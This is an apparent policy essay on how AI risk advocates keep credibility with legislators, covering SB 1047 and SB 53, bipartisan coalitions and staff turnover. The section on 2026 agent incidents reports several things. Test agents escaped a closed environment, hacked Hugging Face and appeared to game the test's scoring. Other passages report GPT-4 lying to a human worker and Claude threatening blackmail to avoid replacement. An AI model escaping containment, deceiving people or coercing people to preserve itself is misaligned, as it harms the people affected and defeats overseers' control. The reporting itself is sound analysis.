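Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, says his group worried most about bioweapons, intelligence explosions (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems) and gradual disempowerment (people slowly handing over control). The first two would at least produce events that other people could observe, but there might never be a date when anyone could say that gradual disempowerment had happened.

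### Facts that a lawyer or an engineer can check

Facts about law look like the easiest place for a newcomer to start, because many offices don't know them. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an American advocate who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. The information was useful but only partly true. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations claimed the opposite in 2025, while lobbying on SB 53, the AI safety bill California enacted that year. They cited general state and federal protections that already apply to AI workers, in a letter reproduced in *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

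A group of experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom described the gap more exactly. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law, but a company can release a model without the checks its own safety policy requires and break no law. Those laws would not protect an employee who reported that. If an aide had repeated the broader claim to an industry lawyer, the lawyer would have corrected it, and the aide would probably have trusted its source less afterward.

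Specialists catch errors about technology quickly too. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why a model gives its answers, had been "resolved". Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that a leading researcher on the problem at Google DeepMind called this massively against the scientific consensus, and that a partner at the firm later retracted it. On the other side of the debate, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology addressed senators at a closed forum that September. On a podcast about the event, he said that the older model GPT-3 couldn't find security flaws in code. It could, though GPT-4 was far better at it, as the Center's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) notes in a correction.

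### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The clearest dated forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months testing whether models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought that in two to three years, without suitable guardrails, there would be a substantial risk of models supplying all of them.

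He based this on growth rates. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that effective computing grew roughly six- to twentyfold a year. They did not directly measure ability in biology, so the step from more computing to a particular laboratory skill was an extrapolation.

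The period Amodei named ended in July 2026, but it is still hard to tell whether his forecast was right. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told the same subcommittee in September 2024 that the company's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. That was a step toward what Amodei predicted, but he was worried about non-experts. His forecast also applied only if there were no guardrails, and Anthropic had already added some, so the absence of an attack does not refute it. A proper test would have novices attempt laboratory work with and without an unrestricted model. Nobody appears to have published such a trial using models from 2026.

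Saunders made two other claims that an aide could try to check. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records him saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. That period ends in September 2027, but AGI's failure to arrive by then would not prove him wrong, because he said only that it was plausible. He also said that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. OpenAI's own announcement that month, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reported that a version trained further for programming scored in the 49th percentile under the contest's submission limits, and passed the gold-medal mark only when allowed 10,000 attempts per problem. An aide who checked the claim in the week of the hearing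 would have found that a sworn witness had overstated the result. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score under contest limits the following year, about eleven months after he made the claim.

### What the agents did in 2026

Until 2026, warnings about how AI systems would behave rested mainly on experiments. The California committee's analysts described several of these to legislators. In one, GPT-4 encountered a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, tried to hire a person to solve it, and claimed to be visually impaired. In another, a version of Claude learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The analysts noted that all this happened in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger. A sceptical aide could reasonably suspect that researchers had built the situations to produce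 the behaviour.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which millions of people share AI models. According to early public accounts summarized in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of groups signed, the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, carried out a multi-stage intrusion and stayed active outside for about four days. OpenAI did not notice for a week. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models at three real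 organizations, during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

These incidents bear out some specific warnings. In 2023, Amodei asked Congress for tests of whether autonomous systems could escape control. Saunders warned of systems that conduct cyberattacks on their own, and said OpenAI put speed ahead of rigorous testing. Both now look more credible. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers of both parties making proposals in response to the incidents.

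The letter's signatories went further and told Congress that "the future experts have warned about has finally arrived". That is fair for autonomous hacking but for little else. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. This fits an old worry about systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, which the California analysts illustrated with a boat-racing program that scored points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. The agents' behavior is much weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over people, or could keep it. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which makes hacking less surprising than it would be from a customer service program. The incidents provide no evidence about biological weapons.

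The letter also contains the sort of small error that opponents look for. Its signatories refer to a 2025 "GTIG cyber campaign" that used Claude, but Anthropic called the group behind that campaign GTG-1002. GTIG is Google's threat intelligence team.

### The charge of alarmism

Critics say that warnings of catastrophe are speculative and draw attention away from harms that legislators could address now. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, told Fortune (2024) that practical legislation would deal with uses, such as self-driving cars or a scammer who clones the voice of someone's mother. Newsom made a similar complaint in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and did not think the bill reflected an empirical analysis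 of where AI systems were heading.

Some of those who give the warnings partly agree. Amodei told senators that long-term risks might sound like science fiction and were hard to approach through policy because they were abstract and distant. He suggested working on nearer dangers as practice.

The usual reply is that waiting for proof can also do harm. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the California analysts quote, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove useless, but late ones may not work if capabilities jump suddenly. This is a good argument for cheap measures that would help in either case, such as the outside audits and whistleblower protections that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recommended alongside Saunders. It's a weaker argument for expensive ones. It also doesn't help an advocate build a record of accuracy, because a law that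 prevents the harm will make the warning look mistaken. After the incidents of 2026, warnings about escaped agents can no longer be dismissed as speculation, but warnings about extinction are about as open to that charge as before.

### What each side said about SB 1047

SB 1047 comes close to a test of whether legislators punish inaccuracy, because anyone could check each side's description of the bill against its text. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that a developer had spent more than $10 million altering. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, follow a written safety protocol, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares four claims by opponents with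 the bill's text.

Two of the opponents' claims about SB 1047 were plainly misleading. Andreessen Horowitz said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for certain hazardous purposes. The bill at that point required "reasonable assurance", and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Opponents had some basis for raising the risk of prison, since *California Senate Passes SB 1047* points out that the state itself expected "increased incarceration costs". But developers would have submitted safety documents under penalty of perjury, and a perjury conviction in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. An honest failure to anticipate misuse would not have met that standard.

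Opponents also said that the bill would burden start-ups and academics, but its cost thresholds excluded nearly all of them. The remaining dispute was over the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would devastate open-source AI, because a developer cannot shut down a model that strangers have already downloaded. Lovely calls her claim false, and adds that Li did not disclose Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company. Brookings calls it ambiguous. A June amendment limited the requirement to copies that a developer controlled, but another phrase in the bill still seemed to cover any large model, and Wiener did not fix the wording until the final version. Brookings's view is more accurate, and it supports SB 1047's critics on one point of drafting.

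Some claims spread from one respected source to another. Several members of Congress wrote that the bill would require firms to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. One of the bill's sponsors replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and these members in her statement opposing the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in its letter. An aide who asked around would have heard the same objections from several impressive people.

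Other claims were predictions. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and The Nation (2024) reported warnings that it would hand the lead in AI to China. These predictions can't be tested because the bill was vetoed.

Supporters' descriptions were closer to the bill's text but also inexact. One supporter wrote in CalMatters (2024) that the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, although the thresholds were $100 million and, for altered models, $10 million. The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, advertised that the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, had been eliminated, although a smaller board was to replace it. In one public appeal, supporters blamed lobbying and misinformation for stalling the bill in committee, but the committee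 was holding it under a routine procedure for bills with significant costs.

The misleading claims seem to have had some effect in the legislature. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with the less demanding "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks that misrepresentation of the old standard probably played a part. He also dropped the perjury clause. It is harder to blame the claims for Newsom's veto. In his veto message, he did not mention jail or a requirement to prove the impossible. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which is almost the opposite of saying that it would crush start-ups. San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition, and their number may have mattered more to him than their arguments.

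### Whether anyone paid for it in the SB 53 negotiations

There is little sign that misdescribing SB 1047 reduced a source's influence over SB 53 a year later. After the veto, Newsom chose Li as one of three leaders of his expert group, and Tech Policy Press reports that Wiener's office revised SB 53 to match the group's report more closely. The example is imperfect, because Li's claim about SB 1047 had been the most defensible of the four and Newsom is a governor, not a legislator. Still, he clearly did not let one disputed article outweigh her scientific career.

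Industry opponents kept their access too. Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade association, and the committee's analysts wrote that he had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. The amendments removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took whistleblower protection away from contractors. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted each change, Wiener's staff said they could not answer, so outsiders can't tell whether opponents who made accurate claims won more concessions than those who made inaccurate ones.

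Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator are not on the committee's list of opponents of SB 53. They may have lost standing, cared less about a weaker bill, or left the work to trade associations. The Center for AI Safety is not on the list of supporters, but its absence doesn't show that it lost credibility, because the analysts quoted its director twice on the dangers of AI. Anthropic, which had asked for major changes to SB 1047, gave Wiener's office technical help and became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED reported. Dean Ball, whom Lovely had singled out as a good-faith critic of SB 1047, told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices".

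One pair of bills can't settle the question, but the result fits the suspicion that a legislature will keep dealing with a large industry no matter what it said the year before. A small advocacy group probably shouldn't count on the same treatment.

California's legislators found another way to discourage false claims. SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers must also publish their safety plans. All developers of such models must report serious incidents to the state, which will send legislators anonymized summaries from 2027. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, calls this "evidence-generating policy". It should give others more facts for checking what advocates and their opponents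 say. Newsom has since signed SB 813 and AB 1405. LaCasse reports that under these laws the state will designate independent bodies to assess new models and set up a register of AI auditors.

### Being careful and being remembered

García Martínez of ControlAI recommends habits that would protect an advocate's record. She tells lawmakers how certain she is of a claim and when a question falls outside her expertise. She also gives every party the same message, because an advocate who adjusts it will eventually look inconsistent. She argues that lawmakers hear confident people all day, so they find it disarming when a visitor doesn't put on a performance. This advice comes from experience, and nobody has tested it by comparing advocates who follow it with confident ones.

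Qualifications tend to disappear as a claim passes from person to person. The California analysts described an exercise at MIT in which students with chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained detailed protocols for making them. The analysts wrote "at least in theory" but left out the researchers' caveat, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #10*, that models could not yet provide full instructions for causing a pandemic. At the 2024 Senate hearing, Toner testified that many people inside AI companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be one to three years away. Senator Richard Blumenthal, opening the same hearing, mentioned both ranges but called one to three years "the latest prediction".

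Against advice, ControlAI kept its most memorable word, "extinction", in its statement for lawmakers, and more than 100 UK parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026. The opening sentence is carefully worded. It asserts only that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which anyone can verify, even though the risk itself can't be checked. García Martínez is less careful when she writes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "cannot be developed safely or controllably" without saying how sure she is, as her own rule requires.

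Toner's statement to senators was both careful and memorable. She said she did not know how much time they had to prepare for AI smarter than humans, or how hard it would be to control. She was more vivid about the companies, which she said admit that they lack a good science of how their systems work, then cite profit and market pressure as their main motives and promise to be "extra, extra safe".

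## Standing with both parties

A source can be right for years and still have credibility with only one party. Aides in the other party may never call, or may assume that the source's information is slanted toward their opponents. AI risk groups in Washington usually respond by calling themselves bipartisan or nonpartisan. By this they can mean that they stay out of elections, know people in both parties, back bills with sponsors from both, or draw staff and donors from both.

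Staying out of elections and working with both parties don't always go together. A charity can stay out of every election and still talk only to Democrats. A campaign fund takes sides in every race it enters, even if it supports friendly candidates in both parties.

### What each kind of balance is good for

If a group stays out of an election, the winner won't remember it as an enemy. US tax law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates, so many groups must stay neutral, and their neutrality is little evidence of their leanings.

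Relationships in both parties protect an advocacy group against a change of majority. When control of a chamber changes, every committee gets a new chair, and aides who had been in the minority start drafting the bills. A group that knew only the old majority's counsel then has to introduce itself to the new majority's staff when they are busiest.

Sponsors from both parties matter because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to keep debate going, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. The main exception is reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. The president can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. According to a November 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, the filibuster and the veto are likely to favour bills backed by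 both parties in the 120th Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Donald Trump will still be president.

Hiring staff from both parties has a more practical benefit. Someone who has worked for a Republican knows which arguments will seem natural to a Republican office and which it will reject outright. Donors from both parties also make it harder for opponents to call a group a partisan front. But this kind of balance is the easiest to fake, because a group can hire a few Republicans without letting them decide anything.

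### Coalitions that committee chairs notice

Research on whether any of this helps is mostly indirect. The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz compared interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 with how committees handled them. As he explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the bills that chairs took up tended to have supporters from many industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones. Campaign contributions from a bill's supporters had no statistically detectable association with committee action.

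Lorenz thinks that chairs treat a diverse coalition as a sign that a bill can pass. A committee has time for only some of its bills, and a chair would rather not spend it on one that will fail later. Support from many industries suggests that many members will have constituents who give them a reason to vote yes. The association between diverse support and committee consideration was stronger under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy more people. The periods of divided government he studied include the last two years of George W. Bush's presidency, when a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress, as Trump will from January 2027.

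However, Lorenz measured diversity of interests, not of parties. A hospital association, a union and a patients' charity would count as diverse even if all three dealt only with Democrats. Groups may also prefer to endorse bills they already expect to move, in which case the coalition results from the bill's prospects and does little to improve them.

*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that the make-up of a coalition could also matter because legislators and their staff save effort by judging whether the coalition is credible, and pay less attention to what it claims. If so, the signatures of two unlikely allies on a letter may influence them more than the letter's arguments.

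### Party differences in trust in scientists

AI risk advocates often rely on scientists to make their case, but scientists do not have equal standing with the two parties. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), traced the scientific papers cited in about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 think tank documents. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

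The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the papers appeared in both parties' documents, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. This held even when both sides wrote about the same question. A left-of-center and a right-of-center think tank each published a document on the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists, judges and political journalists.

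| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists, at least partly, to create unbiased and accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| Trust them completely to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Rate the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine "very trustworthy" on policy | 61.2% | 22.8% |
| Rate the American Association for the Advancement of Science "very trustworthy" on policy | 40.7% | 8.2% |

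The gap is large, but nearly two thirds of the Republicans still trusted scientists at least partly, so an AI scientist can still be useful in a Republican office. The survey also mixed congressional aides with many people who never brief a legislator. And people may cite research in public documents more because it helps their argument than because it persuaded them. Furnas and colleagues checked whether Republican committees rely on other experts instead, such as witnesses from outside universities and research bodies, but their preliminary analysis found no sign of this.

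In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that computer science papers drew citations from both parties at only 20 to 25% of the rate expected by chance, compared with about half for economics papers. Papers cited by both parties were older than those cited by only one, and fewer were preprints, which is unfavorable for AI, where researchers publish many of their findings as preprints. The computer science figure is the most relevant one for AI, but the field covers far more than AI, and the congressional documents stop at the end of the 116th Congress in January 2021. Few legislators had heard of AI catastrophe by then, so neither party had much reason to cite research on it.

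Think tanks have some reason to look for research that both sides accept. Think tank documents that cited papers used by both sides received 36.9% more citations in other policy documents, and the difference was larger for right-of-center think tanks (65.0%) than for left-of-center ones (25.6%). This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful think tanks both choose better papers and write more useful reports.

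### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

AI risk groups won with support from both parties on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed the bill with a ten-year ban, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia later admitted that she hadn't known it was there. Supporters of the ban, including technology companies and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American firms in their race against China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, led the effort for the ban in the Senate. The bill was going through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats.

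Conservatives had been working against the ban for weeks. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation among the ban's opponents, along with more than 140 civil society groups organized by the nonprofit Demand Progress. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. State attorneys general also wrote, 40 of them according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* and 37 by another count. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that parents whose children had died as a result of online harms appealed to lawmakers too.

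The ban nearly survived all this. On Sunday, June 29, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and the use of creators' likenesses. By Monday night she had abandoned the deal, and people disagree about why.

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, credits two Trump allies with killing the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, took over the first hour of Steve Bannon's podcast on Monday morning and urged listeners to call their senators. He claims that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she walked away from the compromise. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek, who handles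 government affairs for the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk group, said things had basically happened as Davis and Bannon described. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives another explanation. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the compromise might not protect the state laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day. Transformer thinks Blackburn might not have changed her mind without LawAI and two advocacy groups that had helped build the coalition, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. On Monday evening she said in a statement that the text could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her concern for kids and creators could have come from LawAI's analysis, but Davis's complaints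 were about the same things, so we can't tell from the statement who persuaded her.

The margin greatly overstates how many Republicans anyone persuaded. By late Monday evening Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Susan Collins all opposed the ban, which gave them a majority with the 47 senators on the Democratic side. Most of the other 48 Republicans who voted to remove the ban, including Cruz, seem to have given up on it once they saw that it would fail. They had been hoping for a statement from Trump to justify voting for it, but he never took a specific public position, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal, and *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* explains that he was voting against every amendment on principle.

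So a handful of senators decided the matter, and at least two of them, Hawley and Paul, were already hostile to large technology companies. The AI risk groups probably helped. They found a flaw in the text that staff could check for themselves, and they had helped assemble the opposition. But the political risk for a Republican who supported the ban came from governors and podcasters with their own standing in the party.

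Transformer called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and said a ban limited to state laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. In late 2025 the White House and technology lobbyists tried to put a ban like the one that had failed into the annual defense bill. UnHerd (2025) described the same sort of alliance against it, from Gavin Newsom to the Republican governor of Florida, Ron DeSantis, and Republican leaders dropped the idea. The alliance had won twice, but both bans threatened child-safety laws as well as laws on catastrophic risk, so Transformer's claim about a narrower ban hasn't been tested directly.

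Some of these allies reject the AI risk groups' central claim. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes the investor Roger McNamee, a fierce critic of the AI companies, who says that a statistical process applied to stored data cannot pose an existential risk. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, objects to AI on religious grounds and calls trying to create a mind greater than the human one blasphemous. Both men can sign a safety group's letter without trusting its forecasts. A senator who joins such a coalition may be acting for any of its members' reasons, so the vote is weak evidence that Republican offices would trust an AI risk group on anything else.

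### Writing a bill that Republicans could support

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy thinks that AI risk advocates caused some of their own trouble with Republicans. He argues that from 2022 to 2024 they ignored his advice to insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed, and that many of them looked to the Biden administration instead. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, which needed no Republican sponsors, and Trump cancelled it when he returned to office. Green-Lowe thinks the order could have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because it made companies report test results but didn't stop them from releasing a model that did badly. He also thinks that going around Congress made the laws he wanted harder to pass.

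One reader who argued the point with him had welcomed the order at the time because it drew attention to safety tests and made rules on training models seem more normal. Green-Lowe's own experience also suggests that the damage was limited. The Republican staffers he spoke to in 2025 were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

Bipartisan efforts in those years did not become law either. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023, but by the spring of 2025, according to Green-Lowe, they had not turned it into a bill. Two Republicans, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in a framework that became a bill in December 2024. The bill dealt with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, which both parties already worry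 about. Reaching agreement meant leaving out the danger of an AI system whose aims differ from people's, which many AI risk advocates consider the gravest risk.

The Center for AI Policy tried a smaller concession. It had published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House. A year later it rewrote the bill to suit Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to government agencies. Outside auditors would check the most advanced systems, but a small federal office could still block a release if an audit did not satisfy it. Companies would mind that power most, and a Republican aide might have noticed that the bill kept it. The group was already short of money when it released the new version, and it later closed, so the rewrite was never properly tested.

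A draft bill with sponsors from both parties may also work against advocates. The framework that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would restrict state regulation of AI, roughly what the 2025 coalition had fought. Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* reported that two more Democrats and two more Republicans were prepared to sign on. LawAI, whose analysis had helped defeat the moratorium, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced AI systems, but expected opposition from both parties. An advocate who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept weaker state powers in exchange for strong federal rules. But that would probably seem like a betrayal to the parents' groups and governors who supplied much of the coalition's strength in 2025, and whose support the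 advocate would need again.

### Humans First and the accusation of cover

The campaign group Humans First began by trying to unite left and right in one organization. At a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026, Allen represented Trump's supporters, and the organizers included Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as a grassroots conservative organization under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right use different language and work in completely different ways, so the joint campaign "just wasn't going to work".

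The conservative version soon won support that the mixed one probably couldn't have. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. If Kremer is right, advocates may get further with a separate group for each party than with one that tries to speak to both, because each group would have standing in its own party.

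This arrangement also invites suspicion. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and the Examiner traces its early funding to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor and belongs to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to use money and careers to do the most good. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused the group of repackaging a regulatory programme for conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claimed more broadly that effective altruists had retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", while their staff, donors and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

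The Bull Moose Project put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years. The Examiner introduced this as money for shaping the debate about AI, but the total as reported also covers left-of-center political causes and nonprofit grantmaking in general. It comes to nearly $1 billion a year, almost a quarter of the roughly $4.2 billion that all interests together spent on federal lobbying in 2023. AI advocacy alone could not plausibly have accounted for that much. The Examiner gives no breakdown and no separate figure for AI, and no independent count appears to confirm the total. The figure is best read as an opponent's estimate of all the movement's giving.

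Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said, adding that she was still raising funds. A published list of donors would do more to settle the question. Encode has faced a similar charge over its work on AI bills in Republican states. Its co-executive director, Adam Billen, told the Washington Examiner in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* that the group is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The article also reports that a seven-year veteran of Open Philanthropy runs the Secure AI Project, another group behind such bills.

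The critics are right about some of the origins of Humans First. They also have a point about its policy, since approval before release closely resembles what the Center for AI Policy wanted long before Kremer took over. But Bannon was attacking AI companies on his show a year before he signed her letter, and he and the other signatories put their own names to it. An aide to a conservative senator can believe both that effective altruists helped start Humans First and that many conservatives agree with it. The aide would still be sensible to ask who funds it now. Kremer's part in the January 6 rally gives Democratic offices a different reason to avoid the group.

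### Whom to work with after November 2026

Two days after the election that gave Democrats both chambers, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to the party's leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, asking them to keep allies of Big Tech from chairing the committees that will deal with AI. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups wanted chairs who would support binding safeguards, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from super PACs funded by the technology industry. Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project led the effort.

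There is a good argument for the letter, since a chair can block a bill and only the majority party chooses chairs. The groups were also asking about conduct in office, not endorsing candidates. But Woolf describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as bipartisan, Encode calls itself nonpartisan, and both had worked alongside Republican governors the year before. The letter they led presented the midterm result as a demand for stronger guardrails, and a policy adviser at Demand Progress told the two Democratic leaders to take "this mandate seriously". A Republican aide could easily conclude that these groups had sided with the Democrats. The same conditions would make sense for the senior Republican on each committee, and a matching letter to Republican leaders would take little work.

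Contacts in the minority are worth having because they may later gain power. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, led its Democrats in 2025, when she joined Blackburn in sponsoring the amendment against the moratorium. She has since proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. If she becomes chair, advocates who worked with her in the minority will have a contact who can schedule markups.

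Even with Cantwell in the chair, most bills will need Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's signature. His administration has opposed binding safety mandates. The National Law Review gives the best odds to measures that already have support in both parties, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports, but neither would do much about an AI system that escapes its developer's control. To pass anything stronger, advocates would need to change Trump's mind, and Bannon and Davis have a better chance of doing that than the groups that wrote to Schumer and Jeffries.

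## What staff turnover and elections erase

An advocate who got to know Maria Cantwell's committee aides in 2025 will benefit in January 2027 only if those aides still work for her. Many legislative aides leave sooner, and the whole office closes when a member loses an election. How much credibility the advocate loses depends on who leaves and where they go.

### Four ways to lose a contact

An aide can switch to a different subject, move to another office or leave the legislature. The member can retire, die or lose an election.

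| What happens | What the advocate loses | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The aide changes portfolio | The person who reads AI bills for that member | The aide's trust, and an easy introduction to the successor |
| The aide changes office | The link to the old member | The aide's trust, now in a different office |
| The aide leaves the legislature | Someone who can act on the advocate's word | Whatever the aide told the member and colleagues about the advocate |
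| The member goes | Every contact in the office | The trust of those aides who find other jobs in the legislature |

A change in an aide's portfolio does the least damage and is the hardest to see from outside, because pay records show the same aide with the same employer. The aide may still trust the advocate on AI, but colleagues now take their AI questions to someone else. The advocate then depends on the aide to tell that successor which outside experts were reliable. This passes on some of the experts' credibility, though the successor has only the aide's word for it.

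When a member leaves, much more is erased. The Congressional Research Service notes that a retirement or defeat can end staff jobs abruptly. Fong, Lowande and Rauh found that 30% of those aides were still in Congress a year later, which implies that most do not come back soon. Written work survives a departure better. Mitt Romney retired from the Senate in January 2025, weeks after he and his colleagues introduced their bill on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The bill lapsed with that Congress, but his cosponsors stayed, and any office could reuse the text.

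The relationship can also end on the advocate's side, when a lobbyist changes jobs or a group closes, as the Center for AI Policy did.

### How fast aides leave

LegiStorm, a company that compiles congressional pay records, publishes the most recent turnover figures. Its turnover index gives more weight to the departure of better-paid staff. LegiStorm's *About Turnover* explains that the company adds up the full annual salaries of the full-time staff who left an office during a year, then divides the total by what the office actually paid its full-time staff that year. For example, an office that pays $1.2 million in salaries and loses a chief of staff on $180,000 and two aides on $60,000 each has an index of $300,000 ÷ $1.2 million, or 0.25. If it had lost four staff assistants on $50,000 each instead, the index would be 0.17, even though more people would have left. An aide who moves from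 a member's personal office to that member's committee does not count as a departure.

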